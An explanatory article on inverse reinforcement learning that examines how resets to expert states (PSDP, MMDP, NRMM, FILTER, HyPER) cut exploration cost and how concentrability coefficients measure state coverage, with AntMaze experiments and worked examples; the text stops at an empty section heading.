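# Reset distributions in inverse reinforcement learning: how much of the expert's states they need to cover

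## What are inverse reinforcement learning, resets and state coverage?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a task by demonstration. An expert, either a person or another program, supplies recordings of the task done well. The method uses them to infer a reward, which is a numerical score for behaviour. A learner then practises by trial and error to earn as much of that reward as it can.

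The practice takes the most work. Suppose the task is to walk through a maze, and the learner has recordings of an expert walking the route. In a simulator, a practice run can begin at the entrance or at any point the expert passed through. If it begins halfway along, the learner doesn't have to get there first. The question is whether the learner must practise from all of these points or whether some of them are enough.

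### Basic terms

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For a walking robot, it includes the position of the body, the angles of the joints and how fast each part is moving. An *action* is what the learner does in a state, such as applying torques to its joints. The environment then moves to a new state. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state. An *episode* is one run of the task, and the *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in it. A *reward* function $r$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and $J(\pi, r)$ is the average total reward per episode under $\pi$.

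The *advantage* of an action compares it with the policy's usual behaviour in the same state:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ onwards under the policy, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the learner first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. Suppose that at a junction, left leads to a goal worth 1 and right leads to a dead end worth 0. A policy that turns each way half the time has an expected reward of 0.5 from there, so left has an advantage of +0.5 and right has an advantage of −0.5.

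The *state distribution* of a policy, $d^{\pi}$, describes how often the policy visits each state when it runs from the task's true start:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Pr(s_h = s)$$

The sum adds the probabilities of being in state $s$ at each step $h$, and dividing by $H$ gives the expected share of the episode spent in $s$. A policy that spends 40 steps of every 100-step episode in the first corridor puts a weight of 0.4 on that corridor.

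### Copying actions and learning rewards

*Behavioural cloning* is the most direct way to use demonstrations. It fits a policy by supervised learning, treating the expert's action in each recorded state as the correct one, and needs no access to the environment. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a car that has copied a right turn at one intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. Errors can also compound, because one mistake may take the learner to states that are not in the demonstrations.

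*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which cloning chooses the wrong first move. At each step in a three-row grid, the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row. The expert always keeps to the middle row, and the aim is to stay in the top two. Suppose the learner sometimes slips down a row on its second move and stays in its row on every later move. Cloning copies the expert's first move and stays in the middle row, so a slip leaves the learner in the bottom row for the rest of the episode. The expected loss is the probability of the slip times the $H-1$ steps that remain. A learner that tries out its own later moves discovers that it should move up first, because a slip then only returns it to the middle row and adds no loss.

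Inverse reinforcement learning gives the learner this kind of practice, and practice needs a score. The demonstrations alone do not settle which score to use: many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour at all. The methods in question here avoid betting on a single reward. They seek a policy that does about as well as the expert under every reward in some large class, which Swamy and colleagues write as a two-player game. Under a given reward $r$, the gap $G$ is the amount by which the expert outscores the learner:

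$$G(\pi, r) = J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r)$$

One player chooses the reward to widen this gap, and the other chooses the policy to narrow it:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; G(\pi, r)$$

- $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, which the learner knows only through the demonstrations.
- $\Pi$ is the policy class, the set of all policies the learner could end up with. For a neural network of fixed size, it contains one policy for each setting of the network's weights.
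- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward class. For a self-driving car, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, suggest that it might include functions that capture keeping to the centre of the lane and obeying speed limits.
- The maximum selects the reward with the largest gap, and the minimum selects the policy for which that largest gap is smallest.

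The theory assumes that the unknown true reward lies in $\mathcal{R}$. The learner's shortfall on the real task then cannot exceed the largest gap, so a policy that closes that gap performs as well as the expert there.

An algorithm plays the game by alternating two steps. In the reward step, it runs the current policy and adjusts the *discriminator*, the learned reward function, to score the expert's trajectories above the learner's. In the policy step, it trains the policy by reinforcement learning to collect more of the new reward. Suppose the expert spends 60 steps of a 100-step episode in the north corridor and the learner spends 20. A reward of 1 for every step in that corridor gives the expert 40 more points than the learner, and training on that reward leads the learner to spend more time there. The next reward step then has to use some other difference. The process has succeeded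 when no reward in the class scores the expert much higher than the learner.

In most versions, the discriminator changes slowly, while the policy step is meant to fully optimize the policy for each new reward. Each iteration therefore contains an entire reinforcement learning problem, including the exploration. Swamy and colleagues find this counter-intuitive because it replaces the fairly easy problem of imitating an expert with repeated attempts at a harder one.

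### Resets and the states they cover

A *reset* puts the environment into a chosen state to start a new episode. The *reset distribution*, $\rho$, gives the probability of each starting state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, $\rho$ equals $\mu$, the task's true start distribution, but training episodes can start from different states than test episodes. Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) point out in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* that episodes from the true start may rarely reach some states that are very important to the task, which slows learning. A policy trained with resets can run without them afterwards.

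How freely a learner can choose its starting states depends on its access to the environment. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several kinds:

- With online access, every episode begins at the true start.
- A local simulator also lets the learner return to any state it has already visited.
- Access to a reset distribution lets the learner begin episodes from states drawn from a given distribution, as well as from the true start. Theorists often call these "μ-resets", using μ for the distribution that appears here as ρ.
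- A generative model lets the learner name any state and action and observe the reward and a next state.
- Hybrid resets combine a local simulator with a reset distribution.

The generative model is an idealisation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it removes the need for exploration, because the learner can query a state without finding a way to reach it. A local simulator is weaker but still valuable. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) cite Go-Explore, an algorithm that returned to earlier states in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and beat the best agents without that ability by a wide margin. *Expert resets*, which start episodes from states in the demonstrations, belong with the third kind of access, because the demonstrations give the learner its reset distribution.

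Physics simulators make such resets simple. The documentation of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, describes functions that read out a simulation's state and write it back, and says that two copies with identical full states then evolve identically (MuJoCo's *Simulation* page). A physical robot can't be dropped into mid-stride with every joint moving at the right speed. Where direct resets are unavailable, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues approximate them by training a behavioural cloning policy on the states they would like to start from, running it from the true start for a random number of steps, and then letting the learner take over. The learner can then start only from states that the cloned policy reaches.

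Espinosa-Dice and colleagues compare three common sources of starting states using three versions of one inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. MM resets to the true start, so the learner has to discover the whole route. FILTER resets to expert states, which puts the learner on the route. GUITAR resets to some other chosen set of states. It uses data from a different policy where that exists, which might come from a weaker demonstrator or a robot at play, and otherwise uses a subset of the demonstrations. The reset distribution changes where the learner practises, but the learner still imitates the expert because the discriminator learns from the expert's demonstrations in all three versions.

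*Coverage* is the extent to which a reset distribution $\rho$ gives weight to the states that a *comparison policy* visits. The comparison policy $\pi$ is the one whose performance the learner is meant to match. If $\pi$ passes through a corridor and $\rho$ gives that corridor no weight, the learner never starts there and has to reach it from other states. Theorists measure the mismatch between $\rho$ and the states $\pi$ visits with the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of $d^{\pi}(s)$ to $\rho(s)$ over all states. With ample demonstrations, resets to all the expert's states cover the expert well, and in the worst case they reduce the amount of practice needed from exponential in the horizon to polynomial.

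### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Papers on imitation learning use "sample efficiency" for two quantities. One is the number of demonstrations the learner needs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term this way because demonstrations are costly. It proves that, for one form of the min-max game, a measure of excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of expert trajectories.

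The other is *interaction efficiency*, the number of steps or episodes the learner needs in the environment. Resets are meant to reduce this number. A learner can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, even with thousands of demonstrations, it may need millions of practice steps. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count one episode, or part of one, as a sample, whereas experimental papers usually plot individual steps. The two counts differ by at most a factor of $H$.

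### When the learner cannot copy the expert

A problem is *realizable* if the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, so that enough data and computation could in principle produce a perfect copy. Otherwise, it is *misspecified*. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot learning to dunk a basketball from human demonstrations. In simulation, a reset can place the robot in the air beside the rim to practise putting the ball through the hoop. If its motors are too weak for the jump, it will never reach that position in a real attempt and would do better to learn a layup.

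Which states the resets should cover depends on whether the problem is realizable or misspecified. In a realizable problem, the learner can represent the expert's policy, so the expert is a natural policy to compare it with. In a misspecified problem, the learner may be able to reach some of the expert's states only by reset.

### The AntMaze task

Much of the experimental evidence comes from AntMaze, a simulated navigation task that *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced in its collection of benchmark datasets. A four-legged robot, the "ant", has to walk through a maze to a goal. Each leg has two hinge joints, and an action consists of eight torques, one for each joint. The state has 29 numbers, which describe the ant's position, posture and motion. The learner must therefore coordinate the ant's legs as well as find a route, and the ant may be in the middle of a step in a demonstrated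 state.

The task's own reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* page documents a later version of the environment, in which the ant counts as reaching the goal when it comes within half a metre of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no guidance from such a reward, because every failed attempt scores the same. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner trains on the discriminator's scores instead, and researchers use the task's reward to judge the result.

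Fu and colleagues generated the recordings with a two-level controller, in which a planner laid out waypoints and a trained walking policy steered the ant from one to the next. In the "play" datasets, the ant walks between hand-picked starts and destinations, while in the "diverse" datasets both are random. Each dataset holds about a million steps. The controller tracks the waypoints it has passed, so its action at a given spot can depend on how the ant got there. A policy that uses only the current state may be unable to reproduce that exactly, so "realizable" is an approximation for these data.

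The benchmark's three layouts are Umaze, Medium and Large. Umaze is a compact U-shaped passage, and *DT-JEPA* (2026) describes Large as the hardest layout, with the biggest maze and the longest routes. Episodes are usually limited to 700 steps in Umaze and 1,000 in the other two, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). The Farama version runs at 20 actions per second, so 1,000 steps is 50 seconds of walking.

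## How much interaction do resets to expert states save?

Resets help most when the reward is hard to find. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to choose a reward but not while training the policy, so the learner has to search for behaviour that the demonstrations already contain. Swamy and colleagues prove that this search can take exponentially many steps in the horizon. With resets to expert states, each round of training takes polynomially many steps.

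### The worst case without resets

The proof uses a tree in which every episode starts at the root. The learner picks one of $|\mathcal{A}|$ branches at each step and reaches one of $|\mathcal{A}|^H$ leaves after $H$ steps. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each reward in the class is 1 at a single leaf and 0 elsewhere, and the policy class contains every path through the tree.

The true reward is at the expert's leaf. Every other path scores 0, whether it leaves the expert's route at the first step or at the last, so a failed attempt tells the learner nothing about how close it came. It has to keep trying leaves. To return a policy that comes within half a point of the best possible score, the standard algorithms need

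$$\Omega\left(|\mathcal{A}|^{H}\right)$$

interactions with the environment. The symbol $\Omega$ means that the number grows at least this fast, up to a constant factor.

With two actions and 20 steps, the tree has $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 leaves. Trying each once takes about 21 million steps, and a learner that stops halfway has an even chance of having found the reward. With 30 steps, there are more than a billion leaves.

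The bound holds whether the learner fully optimizes its policy for each new reward or updates it gradually against the average of past rewards. But it applies only to algorithms that ignore the demonstrations during policy training. Behavioural cloning would solve this tree from a single demonstration, without interacting with the environment, because the demonstration contains the right action at every node on the path. The tree is hard for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning because the method discards that information during policy training, and expert resets are one way to use it.

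### Training the last step first

The idea behind the faster algorithms comes from Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell and colleagues published in 2003 for reinforcement learning with a known reward. PSDP trains a separate policy for each step of the episode, working backwards from the last step. Let $\rho_h$ be the distribution of the expert's states at step $h$.

1. Reset the learner to states from $\rho_H$, where one step remains. Choose the policy $\pi_H$ that collects the most reward in that step.
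2. Reset the learner to states from $\rho_{H-1}$. Let it take one action and then let $\pi_H$ finish the episode. Choose the policy $\pi_{H-1}$ that gives the highest total over the two steps.
3. Continue back to the first step, keeping all the later policies fixed.

At step $h$, the rule is

$$\pi_h = \arg\max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_h}\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)} \left[ Q^{\pi_{h+1},\dots,\pi_H}(s,a) \right]$$

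where $Q$ is the reward for taking action $a$ now and then following the policies already trained for the later steps.

In the 20-step tree, the first reset places the learner one move from the rewarded leaf. It tries both branches, scores 1 on the left and 0 on the right, and keeps "left". The next reset places it two moves away. It tries both branches again, and left scores 1 because the move it has already learned completes the route. Twenty such stages take 40 episodes and 420 steps in total, compared with 21 million steps for the exhaustive search, because the learner chooses one move at a time instead of having to guess all 20 together.

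### Two inverse versions: MMDP and NRMM

PSDP needs a reward, which inverse reinforcement learning doesn't have at the outset. Swamy and colleagues therefore combine the backward pass with the game between policy and reward. Their first algorithm is Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP). At each step $h$, starting from the last, it does the following:

1. Draw a state that the expert visited at step $h$ and reset the learner to it.
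2. Take a random action, follow the policies already trained for the later steps, and record what happens.
3. After many such runs, choose the policy for step $h$ that does best against the least favourable reward in the class.

The quantity to minimize in the third step is

$$\epsilon_h = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{H}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_h} \left[ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)} Q_f(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s)} Q_f(s,a) \right]$$

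Here $Q_f$ is the total of the candidate reward $f$ over the rest of the episode when the learner's later policies choose the actions after this one. The first term uses the expert's current action and the second uses the learner's. If $\epsilon_h$ is small, the two actions have similar values of $Q_f$ for every reward $f$ in the class.

A separate policy for every time step becomes unwieldy in long tasks, so No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM) trains one policy for the whole episode. It draws a time step at random, resets to an expert state from that time, takes a random action and lets the current policy finish the episode. It then updates the policy on the results from all rounds so far, which show how good different actions are in the expert's states. The update is "no-regret", meaning that its average performance over many rounds approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight.

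The discriminator in NRMM still learns from complete episodes that begin at the true start. Swamy and colleagues show that this makes comparisons less noisy than scoring the partial episodes that follow a reset. If the rewards at different steps are independent, the variance of a comparison grows with the episode length $H$ as $2H$ for complete episodes and as $H(H-1)$ for partial ones. At 100 steps, the variance is about 50 times larger with partial episodes.

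Each iteration of either algorithm needs at most

$$O\left( \log\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}\right) \frac{H^3 |\mathcal{A}|^2}{\epsilon^2} \right)$$

steps in the environment to bring the error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The total reward after a reset can be as large as $H$. Because the learner picks its first action at random, each run that happens to match a candidate policy has to count for up to $|\mathcal{A}|$ runs. Together, these two facts give the factor $H^2|\mathcal{A}|^2/\epsilon^2$ for the number of episodes, and each episode lasts up to $H$ steps. The logarithm covers the need to compare all policies and rewards at once. MMDP has exactly $H$ iterations. The number for NRMM depends on the problem, but its average error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ or $\log(N)/N$ after $N$ iterations.

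The bound describes how the required interaction grows, but it's a poor estimate of how much a particular task needs. Doubling the horizon multiplies $H^3$ by 8, whereas it squares the number of leaves in the tree. For a short horizon, the bound can exceed the number of steps needed for exhaustive search, even though the backward pass through the 20-step tree takes only 420 steps. The bound also assumes a finite set of actions. The ant in AntMaze has eight continuous torques, and allowing only three settings for each would give 6,561 actions, making $|\mathcal{A}|^2$ about 43 million.

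These guarantees assume that resets follow the expert's own state distribution and that the policy class contains the expert. In *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, Li (2026) proves that with a more general reset distribution, the number of episodes needed can still be exponential in the horizon, even when the policy class contains the optimal policy.

### Why the learner only has to match the expert

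MMDP and NRMM also have "dual" versions, which follow the usual order of inverse reinforcement learning by choosing a reward for the whole task and then training a policy on it. Expert resets seem to create a problem here, because PSDP finds policies that compete with those visiting similar states to the expert, but the best policy for a discriminator's reward may visit entirely different states.

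This can happen in the tree. As Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a learned reward can wrongly give points to another leaf, for instance because of how the reward function was initialized. Suppose it gives the expert's leaf 1 point and a leaf far to the right 2 points. The *best response* to this reward is to go to the leaf worth 2, and finding it could again require searching the whole tree. An *expert-competitive response* only has to score about 1, as the expert does. PSDP with expert resets can find such a policy with little interaction, but it may never find the leaf worth 2.

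Swamy and colleagues first concluded, in an earlier draft, that expert resets would not work in the dual versions. They later proved that an expert-competitive response suffices. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general proof, in which the learner only has to match the expert on average over the rounds. Let $f_i$ be the reward in round $i$, $\pi_i$ the policy trained in that round, and $\bar\pi$ a mixture that picks one of the $N$ policies at random for each episode. Then

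$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\pi_i, f) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G(\pi_i, f_i) + \text{reward regret}$$

where $G$ is the gap to the expert, as before. The first inequality holds because the true reward $r$ is in the class, so the least favourable reward shows a gap at least as large. The second holds because the rewards come from a no-regret method: over many rounds, they separate the learner from the expert almost as well as the best fixed reward would have done. The remaining sum compares the learner with the expert on each round's reward. The optimal policy for $f_i$ appears nowhere, so the learner doesn't have to find it.

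In the example, a policy that reaches the expert's leaf matches the expert's value, even though another leaf is worth more, at 2. If the learner went to that leaf, the discriminator would lower its value in a later round, and the search would have gained nothing. Ren and colleagues note that searching for the best response can also make training unstable, because that response may change greatly from one round to the next.

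### The price: errors that grow with the square of the horizon

In return for cheaper search, MMDP and NRMM accept a weaker guarantee on the final policy. If $\bar\epsilon$ is the average training error, the learner's shortfall is at most

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \le \bar\epsilon H^2$$

For MMDP, this follows from the performance difference lemma, a standard identity under which the total shortfall is a sum over the $H$ steps. Each term is what the learner loses by taking its own action instead of the expert's in one of the expert's states. One wrong action can lose the reward for the rest of the episode, so each term can be as large as $H\epsilon_h$, and the sum can be as large as $\bar\epsilon H^2$.

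The three-row grid, where a slip on the second move can leave the learner in the bottom row for good, shows why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. If an episode has 100 steps and the probability of a slip is 0.1, the error averages only 0.001 per step. A learner that slips from the middle row loses the remaining 99 steps, so the expected loss from that row is 9.9. In a 200-step episode with the same average error, the slip has probability 0.2 and loses 199 steps, so the expected loss is 39.8, about four times as large for twice the horizon.

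Behavioural cloning incurs this loss, but MMDP avoids it by learning to move up first. MMDP trains the first move last, when the faulty second move can no longer change, so its practice runs include the second-move error. From these runs it can learn which departures from the expert's actions have lasting consequences, whereas cloning treats all departures alike.

This advantage depends on the learner being able to protect itself. In another example, Swamy and colleagues place the learner at the edge of a cliff. One wrong action in the first state sends it over, and it then loses a point at every remaining step. It can't move to a safer row beforehand or get back up afterwards. If the learner takes the wrong action with probability 0.1 in a 100-step episode, it loses about 10 points on average. Neither MMDP nor NRMM has a better worst-case guarantee than cloning in this example. Espinosa-Dice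 and colleagues acknowledge that their later analysis has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure whether any policy can recover from a mistake.

Expert resets can also hide such a mistake during training. NRMM spreads its starting points evenly over the episode, so only about one training run in 100 begins at the edge of the cliff, where every real attempt begins. The average training error is therefore 0.001. If the learner had trained from the true start, the measured error would have been 0.1, and the bound would have grown in proportion to $H$ instead of $H^2$.

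More interaction can slow the growth of optimization error with the horizon. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues observe that the optimization term in their bound, $H^2\epsilon$, grows only linearly with the horizon if PSDP solves each time step to an accuracy of $\epsilon = 1/H$. In the sampling bound of Swamy and colleagues, the number of interaction steps is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, so reaching that accuracy would multiply it by $H^2$, though the total would remain polynomial.

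Behavioral cloning is still the better choice when it matches the expert, since it needs no interaction. It often does so when demonstrations are plentiful and the environment behaves as it did for the expert.

### FILTER and its mixing probability

Training from the true start takes a lot of interaction to search for a good policy, but its shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon. Expert resets reduce the interaction but let the shortfall grow faster. Swamy and colleagues combine the two in FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets). Before each episode, FILTER resets the learner to an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise runs the current policy as usual. It is the same as NRMM when $\alpha = 1$ and in effect ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when $\alpha = 0$.

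The value of $\alpha$ can stay fixed or fall during training. If it falls from 1 to 0, the learner can quickly find a reasonable policy from the expert's states and then correct the mistakes that matter from the true start. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the learner practices from both throughout training, so half of all episodes in the cliff example begin at the edge.

The guarantee takes the smaller of two bounds:

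$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \le \min\left( \bar\epsilon H^2,\; \bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}} H \right)$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the error in the expert's states and $\bar\epsilon_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the error from the true start. For 100 steps, errors of 0.001 and 0.02 give bounds of 10 and 2, so the guarantee is the smaller, 2. But the formula doesn't predict how small either error will be for a given $\alpha$. Low error on a mixture of starting states doesn't guarantee low error on each part. Swamy and colleagues could not prove a useful bound for intermediate values of $\alpha$, and they chose $\alpha$ by experiment.

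### The 2023 experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five tasks. Three were locomotion tasks in the PyBullet simulator: Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah. For each, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and gave every learner 25 of its demonstrations. Cloning matches the expert under these conditions, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. The demonstrations had no such replacements. The other two tasks were the "play" and "diverse" versions of AntMaze-Large, where they added no random actions and used the full benchmark datasets as demonstrations.

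The main baseline was MM, the version that begins every episode at the true start. It was already a much improved form of GAIL, a widely used method that trains a policy against a discriminator. The comparison also included behavioural cloning and two variants of FILTER, one that trains its discriminator on the current policy's episodes and one that trains it on episodes from all policies so far. MMDP was impractical because it would need a separate policy for each step, and the tasks can last 1,000 steps.

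Over 10 random seeds, both variants of FILTER found strong policies faster than MM in four of the five environments, and the two variants performed about equally well. This is good evidence that expert resets speed up training, though the gain in tasks like these is much smaller than the exponential gap in the tree.

The best value of $\alpha$ depended on the task:

- In the locomotion tasks, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better than 1. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the learner also has to connect its starting position to the expert's states, for example by learning to accelerate before it can match the expert's stride. A schedule that lowered $\alpha$ over time did no better than the fixed value.
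- In AntMaze-Large, $\alpha = 1$ worked better than any lower value they tried. Their explanation is that exploring a maze is difficult, so expert resets help more. They recommend a higher $\alpha$ for tasks in which exploration is harder.

The learning curves count the steps used to train the policy, in rounds of 5,000, but leave out the four additional complete episodes used for each discriminator update. In a task with 1,000-step episodes, these could add up to 4,000 steps per round. The comparison with MM is still fair because MM collected the same extra episodes.

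The AntMaze runs used the demonstrations for more than resets. Both MM and FILTER began with 10,000 training steps of behavioural cloning, and about half the data in each later policy update came from the expert. The result therefore shows what resets add to a learner already training on expert data.

### Later results on the same tasks

Ren and colleagues explain that the strongest 2023 results relied on *hybrid training*, which mixes expert data with the learner's own experience in each policy update. They found that without expert data in those updates, FILTER and the other interactive baselines scored zero in AntMaze-Large.

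Ren and colleagues then tested two algorithms built around hybrid training. The first, HyPE, which needs no resets, made some progress in the maze but remained below behavioural cloning. It overtook cloning when they added expert resets with $\alpha = 1$. So in this maze, neither resets nor hybrid training was enough alone.

The second algorithm, HyPER, learns a model of the environment and performs the resets inside that model, where practice takes computation but no steps in the real environment. It starts near the end of the expert's trajectories and gradually moves the starting points back towards the beginning, much as PSDP does. In experiments with five seeds, HyPER matched HyPE with resets while using roughly a tenth of the interaction with the real environment.

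On four MuJoCo locomotion tasks, HyPE and HyPER both learned faster from 64 demonstrations than FILTER, which resets to expert states. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because their methods update the policy using the expert's actions as well as its states, while FILTER uses only the states.

Wu and colleagues measured how much interaction expert data saves without resets. On four MuJoCo tasks, they compared learners with and without expert data in the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience a policy trains on. With expert data, the learners recovered 90% of the expert's performance in 140 to 299 iterations of 5,000 steps each. Without it, one learner needed 331 iterations instead of 299, and the other three had not reached that level when their runs ended. The savings ranged from about a tenth to more than half. They caution that expert data in the buffer does not remove the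 worst case, because a standard learner may still have to try every other path in the tree to find out that those paths score badly.

By 2025, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues took it as established that inverse reinforcement learning from the true start does not solve AntMaze-Large. They used $\alpha = 1$ in their runs there.

More recent work has improved the results possible on AntMaze-Large without any interaction. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that plain behavioural cloning scores close to zero on both AntMaze-Large datasets, but ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, scores about 0.80 on the diverse dataset and 0.75 on the play dataset. Such scores can depend considerably on details of the setup. Swamy and colleagues, for instance, attribute their unusually strong cloning results partly to including the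 goal's position in what the learner observes. The ACT scores don't measure the effect of resets, but they give methods that practise for millions of steps a much higher score to beat.

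## Which states does the theory say resets must cover?

MMDP and NRMM start the learner from the expert's full state distribution, but a learner could start from other states, such as those in half of the demonstrations. The standard theory still gives a guarantee if the resets cover every state that the comparison policy visits. The guarantee weakens as the reset frequencies move away from how often that policy visits each state.

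### The gap as a sum of advantages

The argument starts from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to compare two policies. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learner's policy and $\pi$ the comparison policy. Then

$$J(\pi, r) - J(\hat\pi, r) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim d_h^{\pi},\, a_h \sim \pi}\left[ A^{\hat\pi}(s_h, a_h) \right] = H\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi}\left[ A^{\hat\pi}(s,a) \right]$$

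where $d_h^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi$ visits at step $h$. The advantages measure improvement over the learner, but the states and actions come from the comparison policy. An action's value also depends on how many steps remain, so the "state" here includes the step number.

To prove the lemma, run the comparison policy and note the learner's expected future reward, $V^{\hat\pi}$, at every state along the way. On average, the reward from one step plus the change in $V^{\hat\pi}$ equals the advantage of the action:

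$$\mathbb{E}\left[ r(s_h,a_h) + V^{\hat\pi}(s_{h+1}) - V^{\hat\pi}(s_h) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ A^{\hat\pi}(s_h,a_h) \right]$$

Adding these up over the episode cancels every value except the one at the start, which leaves the comparison policy's total reward minus the learner's expected reward from the same start.

We can check this on the 20-step tree with two actions. The expert always goes left and earns 1, while a learner that chooses at random earns $2^{-20}$ on average. At the last junction on the expert's route, left is worth 1 and the learner averages 0.5, so left has an advantage of 0.5. One junction earlier the advantage is 0.25, and it keeps halving back to the root. The 20 advantages add up to $1 - 2^{-20}$, which is exactly the gap between the expert's and the learner's average earnings.

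Under the learner's own state distribution, each advantage is weighted by how often the learner visits its junction, and the sum is only about 0.00002. The learner reaches the last junction on the expert's route in just one episode out of 524,288. Judged by the states it visits, the learner has almost nothing left to improve, even though it is missing nearly all the reward. Kakade and Langford call this a "measure mismatch".

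Training can make the mismatch worse. In one two-state example, a policy trained by gradient ascent began by spending 20% of its time in the second state. It first learned to stay in the other state, where some reward was easy to get. The fraction of time it spent in the second state fell as low as $10^{-7}$, so it had almost no data from the state where it most needed to improve.

### Changing the average to the reset states

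With resets, the learner can measure its advantages at states drawn from $\rho$. The lemma requires an average over $d^{\pi}$, so the next task is to relate the two. Let

$$g(s) = \max_{a} A^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$$

be the largest improvement available from changing one action in state $s$. It is never negative, because the learner's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Then

$$J(\pi, r) - J(\hat\pi, r) \;\le\; H \sum_s d^{\pi}(s)\, g(s) \;=\; H \sum_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\rho(s)}\, \rho(s)\, g(s) \;\le\; H\, C\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\left[ g(s) \right]$$

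$$\text{with}\quad C = \max_s \frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

The first inequality replaces the comparison policy's action with the best available one. The equality multiplies and divides by $\rho(s)$, and the last inequality replaces every ratio with the largest. This largest ratio, $C$, is the concentrability coefficient. It can't be less than 1, because both distributions sum to 1.

The coefficient multiplies the error remaining at the reset states, so it also determines how many training episodes the guarantee requires. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give a modern version of the proof for PSDP, the backward-training algorithm. Their sampling error is proportional to $C$ and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. The number of episodes must grow with $C^2$ to keep the same guarantee, so a coefficient of 4 requires 16 times as many episodes as perfect coverage.

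### An example with four regions

Suppose an expert spends 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of its time in four regions of a maze. Within each region, the resets match the expert's distribution over states exactly, so only the weight they give each region matters. The table gives the ratio of the expert's time to the reset weight in each region.

| Reset weights | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Coefficient |
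|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (same as the expert) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 each (uniform) | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 (reversed) | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0 (last region left out) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | infinite | infinite |

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the reward is at most 1 per step, and the average remaining improvement at the reset states is 0.01. The learner's shortfall is then at most 1 point with the expert's own weights, 1.6 points with uniform weights and 4 points with reversed weights.

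The coefficient describes the worst way the remaining error could be spread. With reversed weights, the whole error might lie in region 1, which receives a tenth of the resets. An average error of 0.01 over all resets would then mean an error of 0.1 in region 1. The expert spends 0.4 of its time there, so the bound before the last step would be $100 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 4$ points. If the error were 0.01 in every region, that bound would be 1 point.

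The guarantee can also become useless when a region's weight is very small. If region 4 receives a weight of 0.001, its ratio is 100 and the bound is 100 points, which is the most the learner could lose anyway.

Mixing in expert states prevents this. If a share $w$ of all resets follows the expert's distribution, every state's weight in the reset distribution is at least $w$ times its weight in the expert's, so the coefficient is at most $1/w$. For FILTER with $\alpha = 0.5$, the coefficient is at most 2.

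### Restart and base distributions

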